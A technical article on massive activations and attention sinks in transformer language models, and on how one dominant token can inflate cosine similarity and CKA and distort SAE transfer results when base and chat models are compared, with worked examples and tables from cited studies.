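The massive activations persist through the middle of the network because each block only adds to the residual stream, and the amounts added there are 100 to 1,000 times smaller in these coordinates. Near the end, one or more blocks add values of similar size and opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward block in layer 2 writes them and the one in layer 31 cancels them. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, layer 7 writes them and the last two layers cancel them.

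Before each block, normalization rescales the vector. Leaving aside learned scales, it computes

RMSNorm(h) = √d h / ‖h‖

In Llama-2-13B, where d is 5,120, dividing by the root mean square reduces the massive activations of 1,264 and 781 to about 61 and 38, and an ordinary value of 1 to 0.05. The normalized vector depends almost entirely on the ratio between the massive values, which is nearly fixed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that cosine similarities between the vectors of different tokens with massive activations varied before the block that writes these values and were close to 1 after it.

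An attention head calculates a key for each token from its normalized vector, and a token attends most to the tokens whose keys best match its own query. The first token's normalized vector is nearly constant, so its key is too. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than the keys of other ordinary tokens, so most of their attention goes to the first token regardless of the text.

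When the cosine between a base model and its chat version is near 1 at the first token, the two models' later blocks do get nearly the same input from that token, because normalization shrinks any differences in the coordinates without massive activations before the next block receives them. The score is misleading only when it is used to describe the models' similarity on the rest of the text.

### Disagreements about the trigger

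Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, give normalization a larger role in creating massive activations, though they still regard the feed-forward block as the main cause. They studied Qwen3-4B, where massive activations first appear at layer 7. Normalization in that layer multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. The first token's vector is concentrated in coordinates with large scales, so after this step it is larger than other tokens' vectors. The feed-forward block then amplifies it much further.

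Part of this disagreement comes from how the learned scales are counted. Sun, Canziani and colleagues multiply them into the next weight matrices, which doesn't change what the model computes. The two studies also differ on how many layers are involved. Shi and colleagues attribute massive activations to a single layer in each model, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the feed-forward blocks in layers 4 and 5 of Qwen2.5-7B both contribute.

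Mao, Chen and colleagues raised a more substantial objection in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026). They checked whether SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged at the first token in six models, and found this approximately true only in Llama-2-7B, where the cosine similarity between SiLU's input and output was 0.97. The similarity was 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B, a larger Alibaba model.

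Mao and colleagues argue that a single coordinate of the feed-forward block's input controls whether massive activations appear. In Llama-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. They then gave the block random vectors. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into either of two other coordinates.

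Let x be the value of the controlling coordinate. When x is very large, each entry of W_gate h is approximately x times a fixed weight. SiLU keeps the positive entries and removes the negative ones. The remaining entries are multiplied by the matching entries of W_up h, which also grow in proportion to x, so the output grows with x². The derivation therefore holds even though SiLU doesn't leave every entry unchanged. In Llama-3.2-1B, almost all of the output comes from one column of W_down, whose few large coordinates are the same as those of the massive activations.

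In both explanations, therefore, the feed-forward block squares one feature of its input. They differ on whether that feature is a general direction s or a single coordinate, and would nearly agree if s lay close to a coordinate axis.

An experiment by Mao and colleagues counts against the claim that a single coordinate controls the attention sink. They overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token of ten sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. Its share was 0.89 at the coordinate's usual value of about 8.8, and stayed near 0.89 for every setting down to −2.5, including zero. It fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. A large value in this coordinate is thus enough to produce massive activations, and a strongly negative one can prevent them, but the attention sink doesn't require a large value.

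### Sinks without massive activations

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together in standard models, but they can be separated. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one feature at a time. They counted an attention head as having a sink if, on average, more than 30% of the head's attention went to a single token in the first half of the text.

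| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function applied to each coordinate instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each attention head, controlled by the current activation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss counted only from position 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

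The second and third rows have many sinks but much smaller activations, while the last row has few sinks and an activation ten times the usual size. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce a sink, and standard normalization makes this mechanism possible.

An attention sink doesn't by itself indicate an inflated similarity score. Researchers need to check the length of the sink token's activation vector, because the cosine is computed from activations.

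### What a chat model inherits

Massive activations arise during pretraining, before chat training begins. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tracked them across checkpoints of Pythia, a family of base models. In Pythia-410m, the three coordinates that were largest at the end of training were already the largest three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Their share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at step 143,000.

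Which coordinates become massive depends on chance. Three training runs of Pythia-410m, identical except for their random seed, ended with different sets:

| Run | Three largest coordinates at the sink token |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

Two models trained separately are unlikely to have massive activations in the same coordinates. A chat model starts from the base model's weights, so it inherits the coordinates, the feed-forward block that writes to them and the attention heads that use them. Chat training is unlikely to change these much, because the massive activations carry almost no information about the text and removing them can ruin the model.

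These values may also change little during training, because normalization shrinks the gradient that passes back through it, and shrinks it more for longer vectors. In a small model, McClendon and colleagues confirmed that the gradient at the sink token is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the token's activation vector. Chat training should therefore have only a weak direct effect on that activation. The effect could be larger than this suggests, because the Adam optimizer scales up small, persistent gradients. McClendon and colleagues studied only pretraining, so applying their results to chat models is an inference.

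In an appendix, Sun, Chen and colleagues examined the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. They found massive activations with largely the same values and positions as in the base models. The comparison consists of plots for example sentences, so it doesn't show how small the differences are. Sun, Canziani and colleagues cite earlier work by Gu and colleagues, who found that attention sinks form in pretraining and persist through instruction tuning.

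Mixtral was an exception because its base version has massive activations at line breaks and its chat version does not. Massive activations inflate similarity only where both models have them. At these line breaks, only the base model's vector points almost entirely along the massive coordinates, so the cosine between the two models' vectors would be low even if all the other coordinates matched.

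The coordinates of massive activations can be evidence that one model was built from another. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have them in coordinate 2070, so Sun, Chen and colleagues suggested that Mixtral's developers had started from Mistral-7B's weights.

### Differences between model families

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test of setting massive activations to zero on more models, this time with a BOS token at the start of the text. The perplexities below are for Wikipedia text.

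| Model | Original perplexity | Perplexity with massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | About 10²⁴ |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OLMo-7B (July 2024) | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.76 | No massive activations found |

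The results vary widely even within a family. The OLMo model from July 2024 depends heavily on its massive activations, while its successor from November 2024 has none by the same definition. Gemma-3-12B depends very little on its massive activations, even though values in the Gemma 3 models exceed 65,536. That is roughly the largest number the 16-bit format float16 can store, so Owen and colleagues had to use a 32-bit format. A massive activation can therefore dominate a cosine similarity while having little effect on the model's predictions, as the outlier dimensions in GPT-2's final layer do.

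Owen and colleagues also ran each model without the BOS token. They found that the token makes a considerable difference in Gemma, though how much varies with the model's generation and size. Two comparisons of the same Gemma models can therefore include different massive activations if only one of them adds the BOS token.

The choice of tokens can also make one family look more affected than another. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) studied 25 models, including several base and chat pairs, and counted how many principal components were needed to explain a given share of the variance in each layer's activations. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components explained 95% of the variance. In Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, the number fell gradually from layer to layer. The largest activation was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

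Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that 99.8% of Llama-3-8B's vocabulary produces massive activations in first position. Li and Subramani could have missed these because they recorded activations only at selected words within sentences, using the last token of any word that the tokenizer had split. By default, the tokenizers for Llama 3 and Gemma put a BOS token first, so no word of the sentence is in first position. The tokenizers for Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia do not, so a sentence's opening word can be the first token. This probably explains much of the difference between the two groups of models. OLMo-2 is a separate case, as its 7B model seems to have no massive activations.

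The same procedure can exclude massive activations in a Llama pair and include them in a Qwen pair. If the Qwen pair has the higher similarity score, chat training may still have changed the Qwen model as much as the Llama model.

### Averaging over all tokens

A massive activation at one token barely affects an average of token-by-token cosines, but it can dominate the cosine between averaged activation vectors.

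Suppose a text has ten tokens. The first has an activation of length 1,500 that is identical in the base and chat models. The other nine have length 50, are at right angles to one another and to the first, and have a cosine of 0.5 between the two models. The average of the ten cosines is 0.55. Now add up the vectors in each model instead, which gives the same direction as averaging them. The first token contributes a shared component of length 1,500, and the other nine contribute a remainder of length 150. The cosine between the two sums is

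(1500² + 0.5 × 150²) / (1500² + 150²) = 0.995

Without the first token, the cosine of the averaged vectors would be 0.5. The effect shrinks slowly as texts get longer. With 100 tokens of the same kind, including the first token still raises the cosine to 0.95.

In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) ran into this problem while debugging. To test whether language models represent related words similarly, he averaged each input's activations over all its tokens. In the three models that predict the next token (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B), almost any two words then had a cosine similarity of about 1.000, even when paired at random. The first position caused this, so he excluded it from the averages in all three models.

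The observation comes with no table of scores, and it compares different words within one model rather than the same text in a base model and its chat version. But the averaging works the same way in both cases. If two unrelated words score about 1.000 within one model, they could also score about 1.000 across a base model and its chat version that share the same massive activation. We could therefore learn almost nothing about chat training from a score of about 1.000 on the same text.

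With the first position excluded, the baseline similarity in layer 8 of Phi-3-mini was still 0.805, higher than the average of 0.689 for pairs of near-synonyms.

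## How a single token can bring CKA close to 1

The centring step in CKA removes a component that every token shares, but it barely reduces a massive activation at one or two tokens. If both models have a massive activation at the same token, CKA can be close to 1 regardless of what has changed at the other tokens.

### Why one token is enough

CKA is the cosine similarity of the two models' tables of dot products between centred activation vectors. Take a text of n tokens. In the base model, let the first token's vector be p, with length M, and suppose for now that the other vectors are short enough to ignore. The mean vector is then p/n. Subtracting it leaves (1 − 1/n)p at the first token and −p/n at each of the others, so every centred vector is a multiple of p. The multiples are

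u = (1 − 1/n, −1/n, ..., −1/n)

and the dot product for tokens i and j is M²uᵢuⱼ. The whole table is M²uuᵀ, a rank-one matrix, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row.

Let the first token's vector in the chat model be q, with length N. The same steps give N²uuᵀ. The two tables differ only by a constant factor, so CKA is 1. In practice, the other tokens add smaller terms to both tables, and CKA approaches 1 as the first token's vector grows.

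Only the lengths of p and q appear in the tables, so the two vectors could be at right angles or point in opposite directions and CKA would still be 1. Massive activations therefore raise CKA if the two models have them at the same token, but they raise cosine similarity only if the two models have them in the same coordinates. The three training runs of Pythia-410m described earlier ended with massive activations in different coordinates. If the first token is the sink in all three, any two could still have a CKA near 1.

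Real activations come close to this idealized case. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on the share of an activation matrix's total squared size that lies along one direction. If the first token has squared length M² and the others have a combined squared length R, that share is at least M²/(M² + R). It is higher if the other tokens also point partly along the first token's direction. In the middle layers of Pythia-410m, the bound was nearly exact and the matrix was close to rank one.

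Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also stopped the first layer's feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B from adding anything to the BOS token. The massive activation did not form, and the entropy of the matrix stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Entropy is higher when the matrix's size is spread over more directions. They did not subtract the mean first, but when one vector is much longer than the rest, subtracting the mean only multiplies the matrix's squared size by about 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of tokens.

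### A five-token example

Suppose a text has five tokens. Token 1 has a vector of length M in both models, at right angles to the rest. The other four have length s and lie along a single line, two pointing each way:

| Token | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M, on its own axis | M, on its own axis |
| 2 | +s | +s |
| 3 | +s | −s |
| 4 | −s | +s |
| 5 | −s | −s |

The base model groups token 2 with 3 and token 4 with 5, while the chat model groups 2 with 4 and 3 with 5. On these four tokens alone, CKA is the squared cosine between (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), which is 0.

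With token 1 included, the table for the base model is M²uuᵀ + s²aaᵀ and the table for the chat model is M²uuᵀ + s²bbᵀ, where a = (0, 1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (0, 1, −1, 1, −1). The lists u, a and b are at right angles to one another, so the two tables overlap only in the part that comes from u. For five tokens, u has a squared length of 0.8, so this part contributes 0.8²M⁴ = 0.64M⁴ to the dot product of the tables and to the squared size of each. The ordinary tokens add 4²s⁴ = 16s⁴ to each squared size and nothing to the dot product. Therefore

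CKA = 0.64M⁴ / (0.64M⁴ + 16s⁴)

| M/s | CKA on all five tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.038 |
| 2 | 0.390 |
| 3 | 0.764 |
| 5 | 0.962 |
| 10 | 0.9975 |
| 14 | 0.9993 |

Because of the fourth power, a token only five times as long as the others can hide a complete regrouping of them. If the other four tokens have a CKA of r between the models instead of 0, the numerator becomes 0.64M⁴ + 16rs⁴. At M = 10s, the overall CKA can only range from 0.9975 to 1, and a value of 0.999 corresponds to r = 0.6.

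In longer texts, the ordinary tokens have more influence on CKA. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that the first token's vector in the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 is about 14 times as long as a typical one. Suppose two models both have such a token, and their vectors for ordinary tokens are unrelated between the models and vary evenly over 20 directions. CKA is then about 0.99 for a text of 100 tokens and about 0.44 for one of 1,000.

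Pooling many texts does not weaken the effect, because each text has its own first token. A thousand texts of 100 tokens give about the same score as one such text, since the proportion of tokens with massive activations is the same.

Debiased CKA corrects for a single dominant token because it leaves out each token's dot product with itself. In the five-token example, token 1 has a dot product of zero with every other token, so M drops out of the calculation and debiased CKA is −0.5 for any M (it can be negative, and with so few tokens the exact value means little). But if two such texts are pooled and their first tokens have the same vector, the dot product between those two tokens is M², and debiasing keeps it. At M = 10s, the debiased score is 0.996.

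### Dominant images in vision networks

The same effect had already appeared in image classifiers. In large networks, many consecutive layers can have a CKA close to 1 with one another, which shows up as a bright block on a chart of layer similarities. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced these blocks to a small number of images.

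Most test images' activations had small projections onto the first principal component, but a few had projections orders of magnitude above the median, and these were the same images throughout the block. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the dominant images all had blue backgrounds. In a second network, identical except for its random seed, they had white backgrounds. In the first network, a plain blue image produced even larger activations than the dominant images did, while a plain white image had much less effect.

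When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% most dominant images, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. The reason is clear when CKA is written in terms of principal components:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance along component i of one set of activations, and uᵢ is the list of the inputs' positions along that component, scaled to length 1. μⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities for the other set. If the first component holds nearly all the variance in both sets, CKA is close to (u₁ · v₁)². That value depends on whether the same inputs stand out in both sets, and a few inputs can determine it. With one dominant token, u₁ and v₁ both equal the list u from the derivation above, apart from scale.

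Nguyen and colleagues still found the blocks when they used a debiased estimator on batches of 256 images. This agrees with the calculation for pooled texts, because a batch would normally contain several dominant images whose activations point in similar directions.

Two networks with different seeds had low similarity within their blocks because different images dominated each network. Language models are less likely to differ in this way because the dominant token is usually the first one. Even separately trained models can share it, and a chat model starts from weights that already make it dominant.

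The vision networks did not need their dominant component, since a training penalty on first components above 20% of the variance removed the blocks without reducing accuracy. In many language models, however, setting the massive activations to zero ruins the predictions. A dominant token can therefore be essential to the model even if it doesn't help measure what chat training changed.

### An outlier in only one model

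An outlier that only one model has lowers CKA instead. Suppose the base and chat models in the five-token example group tokens 2 to 5 identically, but token 1 has length s in the base model and 10s in the chat model. CKA is then 0.245, even though four of the five tokens are unchanged and the fifth points in the same direction.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took two identical copies of a set of activations and moved some of the points in one copy further and further in a single direction. They proved, in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, that the CKA between the copies falls towards a limit that does not depend on the direction. If only one typical point out of n moves, the limit is roughly √D/n, where D is the effective number of directions in which the original activations vary. For 10,000 points and 25 directions, the limit is 0.0005.

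Such a move does not affect what the network does if the next layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues showed something similar with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using activations from just before a network's output. They moved the activations for a whole class of images without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA quickly fell to near 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for one image also lowered CKA, but they had to move much farther.

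They then trained the network to produce chosen CKA values while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after training to make all its layers similar to one another, and 85.4% after training to make them all dissimilar. In the network trained for high similarity, the representations of a group of images from one class had moved far from the others in one direction. This shift emerged from training, since the objective contained nothing about outliers.

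These changes were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues note that they may never arise in many uses of CKA. But language models develop outliers during ordinary training, and chat training occasionally removes one, as it did at line breaks in Mixtral. A text with many line breaks could therefore give Mixtral and its chat version a low CKA even if their representations were otherwise very similar.

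### Why small changes barely lower CKA

CKA responds weakly to small changes even without a dominant token. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, used it to compare each of 17 chat models with itself, on the same questions with and without a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's text). They derived a bound on how much a given change can lower the score. If X and Y are the centred activation matrices and E = Y − X, then

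1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖ + smaller terms

Let A = XᵀX and C = EᵀX, and write ⟨A, C⟩ for the sum of the products of their matching entries. To first order in E, the numerator and denominator of CKA both equal ‖A‖² + 2⟨A, C⟩, so the terms proportional to E cancel in the ratio. For a small change E, the drop in CKA is therefore roughly proportional to the square of its size, and halving E cuts the drop to about a quarter.

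A dominant token makes ‖XᵀX‖ much larger. In the five-token example, this norm is 4s² for tokens 2 to 5 alone. Including token 1 raises it to about 0.8M², or 80s² at M = 10s, so the same change can lower CKA by at most a twentieth as much.

The real drop can be far smaller than the bound. To get from the base model's grouping to the chat model's, tokens 3 and 4 must reverse direction, so ‖E‖² = 8s². The bound on the drop in CKA is then 0.2, but CKA falls by only 0.0025. The bound is larger because it must also cover a worse case, in which the ordinary tokens shift along the first token's direction and so change their dot products with its very long vector.

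Usama and Chang also trained classifiers to identify which of five categories a system prompt came from, using the change it caused in the activations. For the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the classifiers were right 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 21% by chance, while CKA ranged from 0.88 to 1.0. CKA stayed near 1 for safety instructions. Usama and Chang conclude that the models register a safety instruction but do not restructure their computation in response.

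Given the bound, a CKA near 1 doesn't show that a change has no effect on later layers, because a change can be consistent enough for a classifier to detect and still be small compared with ‖XᵀX‖. The differences in CKA between layers were still informative. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the activations at the five layers with the lowest CKA changed the output more than replacing those at the five with the highest.

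The share of layers with a CKA below 0.95 ranged from 4% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 69% in OLMo-2-7B, the model in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations. Dominant tokens could explain part of this range if the comparison included the first token. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the share was 64% in Llama-3.1-70B, and Llama models generally do have massive activations.

As a check, Usama and Chang used Procrustes distance, which measures the gap that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible. Its correlation with CKA was 0.99. But a very long vector also dominates this fit. In the five-token example, the Procrustes score at M = 10s is 0.952 when converted to a similarity from 0 to 1. Agreement between the two measures therefore cannot rule out a dominant token.

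Cárdenas Piepereit used both measures and a third, which compares only each item's nearest neighbours in the two models. A dominant token influences this third measure much less. For example, token 2's nearest neighbour is token 3 in the base model and token 4 in the chat model, no matter how long token 1's vector is.

### English and French in Mistral-7B

Some researchers recommend CKA precisely because averaged activations give misleading cosines. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show that the cosine between two averaged vectors rises with the length of the texts, even if the texts are unrelated. They treat each token's vector as a mean that all tokens share plus random noise. Averaging preserves the mean but shrinks the noise. For texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

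1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is the squared length of the noise divided by that of the mean. If ρ = 1, two single tokens have an expected cosine of 0.5. The averages of two 10-token texts have 0.91, and those of two 100-token texts have 0.99. The same arithmetic applies to a base model and a chat model that have only their mean vector in common, so averaging over a long text can produce a cosine of 0.99 without any massive activation.

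Earlier researchers had used averaged cosines to argue that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Mitra and Kumar tested this on 164 problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. In four code models, the ratio of the solutions' lengths alone explained 52% to 75% of the variation in how close Python appeared to be to the other languages. When they used CKA instead for one of the models, CodeLlama-7B, length and two other predictors together explained only 13% of the variation, down from 72% with cosines, and the effect of length changed sign.

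However, their formula only partly supports their account of Python. It predicts lower cosines for shorter texts, and the Python solutions were the shortest, so length should have made Python look less central overall. Length can still explain why Python looked closer on some problems than on others.

Mitra and Kumar also compared 442 English sentences with their French translations, and 428 with their German translations, in Mistral-7B-v0.1. Length explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity for French and 33% for German, but less than 1% of the variation in CKA. The average CKA was 0.9997 for both language pairs. They interpret this as real convergence in how the model represents the two languages, and recommend CKA as a default measure.

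To calculate CKA between sentences of different lengths, the researchers kept only tokens that appear in both sentences, such as names, numbers and punctuation, and required at least three per pair. They don't state whether these included the BOS token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) notes that Mistral models, like Llama models, put a BOS token at the start of every sequence. This token is the same in English and French, so matching tokens by form would include it unless the researchers removed it.

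If the BOS token was included, it could explain the score. It comes first and can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever sentence follows. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* confirms this for the later version Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the vector was identical across eight prompts and had a length of 265 in the middle of the network. Mitra and Kumar averaged CKA over the middle half of the layers, where massive activations usually persist.

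In the five-token example, a dominant token 14 times the ordinary length gives a CKA of 0.9993 even when the other four tokens have nothing in common. If the CKA of those four alone is only about 0.54, the overall CKA reaches 0.9997. The example is artificial, but it shows that a CKA of 0.9997 is compatible with either moderate or near-perfect similarity between the two languages.

A dominant token would also explain why length had no effect on CKA. In both language pairs, the standard deviation of the score across sentences was 0.001 or less. If one token keeps the score near its maximum, neither sentence length nor meaning can change it much, so the lack of a length effect is weak evidence that CKA was measuring meaning.

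Another possible cause is the small number of tokens, which *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) identifies as a source of inflated CKA. The earlier estimate, d/(n + d), gives about 0.999 for random vectors with Mistral-7B's 4,096 dimensions at three tokens, though real activations would score lower.

A mean vector common to all tokens could also have raised the score if Mitra and Kumar did not centre the activations. They do not mention subtracting the mean in their formula. They also describe CKA as unaffected by any invertible linear transformation in one place and as affected by shifts in another. As Kornblith and colleagues defined it, CKA is affected by some invertible linear transformations but not by shifts.

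The code models provide some indirect evidence:

| Model | Average CKA, Python and other languages | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 0.997 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.913 | 0.063 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.650 | 0.189 |
| CodeLlama-7B-Python | 0.523 | 0.242 |

The CodeLlama models process the same programs with the same kind of tokenizer, so the number of matching tokens can't explain why the 13B model scores so much higher than the 7B ones. Real convergence could explain the gap only if it were nearly complete in the 13B model and weak in the closely related 7B ones.

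A difference in massive activations might explain it. The CodeLlama models are based on Llama 2. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in Llama-2-13B, but also at the first full stop or line break in Llama-2-7B. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that the full stop in Llama-2-7B keeps its massive activation when a BOS token comes first. If CodeLlama-13B inherited Llama-2-13B's pattern, the BOS token would be the only dominant token in both programs and CKA would be near 1.

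In CodeLlama-7B, the second dominant token might match an ordinary token in the other program. When one program has a single dominant token and the other has that one plus a second of equal length and direction, CKA is (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)), or just under 0.5 for long programs. If each program has a second dominant token but the two are at different matched positions, CKA is about 0.25. A mixture of these cases with scores near 1 would produce a middling average and a large spread, as in both 7B models. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it probably doesn't account for the 0.913 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, because that model's tokenizer adds no BOS token.

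A direct test would leave the BOS token in the input but omit its row when calculating CKA. Deleting the token from the input would also change the model's behaviour, because *What Makes Position Zero Special?* found that Mistral's attention sink depends on it. A second test would pair each English sentence with an unrelated French one that shares some of its tokens. If these pairs also scored about 0.9997, the result for translations would not be evidence of convergence. Mitra and Kumar report neither test.

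## Mistral-7B and its chat version, with and without outlier tokens

In July 2024, Kissane and colleagues tested how similar base and chat models are by training an SAE on each and running it on the other. The SAEs transferred well in two of the three pairs, which they took as evidence that base and chat activations are often very similar. The result depended on leaving out a few outlier tokens, about one in 450 in the chat version of Mistral-7B. Including these tokens made the two models look less similar.

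### One model's SAE on the other model's activations

For the Mistral pair, Kissane and colleagues trained both SAEs on the residual stream entering layer 16, halfway through the network. Each SAE had about 131,000 features and was trained on text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. They tested every combination of SAE and model on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the Pile, without chat formatting.

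Explained variance compares an SAE's squared error with the variance of the activations. It is 100% for a perfect reconstruction, 0% for an SAE that always outputs the mean, and negative for anything worse. Loss recovered measures how replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction affects the model's predictions. It is 100% if the prediction loss stays at its normal value and 0% if the loss equals that with the activations set to zero.

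| SAE | Model | Increase in loss | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.12 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 0.28 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |

On the chat model, the base SAE recovered nearly as much loss as the chat model's own SAE. But this score is measured against setting the activations to zero, which raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so an increase of 0.43, four times the one observed, would still score 95%. The problem is worse on the chat model's own replies. When Kissane and colleagues had the model respond to about 50 instructions, the base SAE recovered 97.42% of the loss on the replies, even though it tripled the loss from 0.16 to 0.49. The chat SAE raised the loss to 0.46.

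The gap between the two SAEs is wider in explained variance than in loss, and the two measures can disagree about which SAE is better. On the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE raised the loss less than the chat model's own SAE did (0.24 versus 0.43), but it also explained less of the variance (59.2% versus 76.1%). *Gemma Scope* also reports that base SAEs look worse on chat activations by explained variance than by loss. Its researchers speculate that chat training adds some features that matter little for predicting the next token.

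An SAE can be useful even if its reconstruction is mediocre. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B explained about 50% of the variance in the chat version. The researchers called this result marginal, but interventions on the SAE's features had the intended effect in all 30 test cases.

How well SAEs transfer also depends on the layer, and Kissane and colleagues tested only one layer per model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared base and chat SAEs on the chat version of Dream-7B, a model that fills in masked tokens over several steps. The two kinds of SAE performed almost identically at five layers, but not at the deepest layer tested.

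### Counting the outlier tokens

Kissane and colleagues rescaled the activations to an average length of √d, which is 64 for Mistral-7B, and excluded any longer than 200. This removed 0.22% of the chat model's tokens. They later repeated the test on the chat model with every token included:

| SAE | Outliers | Active features per token | Increase in loss | Explained variance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
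| Chat | Excluded | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% | 1,054 |
| Chat | Included | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% | 1,054 |
| Base | Excluded | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% | 1,327 |
| Base | Included | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% | 724,350 |

The chat SAE reconstructed the outliers well, so they are not inherently hard to reconstruct, but the base SAE failed badly on them. The outliers are so few that, to raise its average squared error from 1,327 to 724,350, their own squared error must average about 330 million, which corresponds to an error vector about 18,000 long. The outliers are probably much shorter than that. If they are 14 times as long as a typical activation, like the first token in the later Mistral-7B-v0.3, their length is about 900. In that case, an output of zero would have given a far smaller error than the base SAE's reconstruction.

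To raise the average number of active features from 126 to 170, the base SAE must have activated about 20,000 features at each outlier, which may explain what went wrong.

Explained variance fell much less than expected from the squared error. Calculated from the total error and total variance, it would be about −21,000%. Kissane and colleagues probably calculated it for each token and averaged the results, which limits the effect of a few very long vectors.

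### Why cosine and squared error disagree

Unlike cosine similarity, squared error depends on absolute size. Suppose the base model's activation at the BOS token has a length of 900, and chat training adds a perpendicular change of length 90. The cosine between the two models' activations is still 0.995, but the squared difference is 8,100, about twice the squared length of an ordinary activation.

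The SAE can magnify this difference. Each feature activates when the activation vector extends far enough in a particular direction. During training on the base model, the SAE learns to keep most features inactive at the BOS token. A change longer than an ordinary activation vector could push thousands of these features past their thresholds, and each would add its own direction to the output. Kissane and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the estimate of 20,000 active features.

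They did not report cosine similarities either. A follow-up post, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, found both effects in Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on mathematics problems. The cosine similarity at the first token was close to 1, but the researchers had to exclude outliers to get stable reconstruction scores.

The same tokens can therefore make two models look nearly identical by cosine and very different by squared error.

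The base SAE's enormous errors raised the chat model's loss only from 1.80 to 1.84, possibly because they mostly made the outlier vectors too long without changing their direction much. Normalization would then remove most of the error before the next block.

### Outliers that chat training moved

Kissane and colleagues also recorded which tokens exceeded the threshold:

| Model | Share of tokens | Where the outliers occurred |
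|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.187% | 63% BOS, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.219% | 53% BOS, 46% newlines |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 0.049% | 100% BOS |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 0.169% | 29% BOS, 71% other tokens among the first ten |

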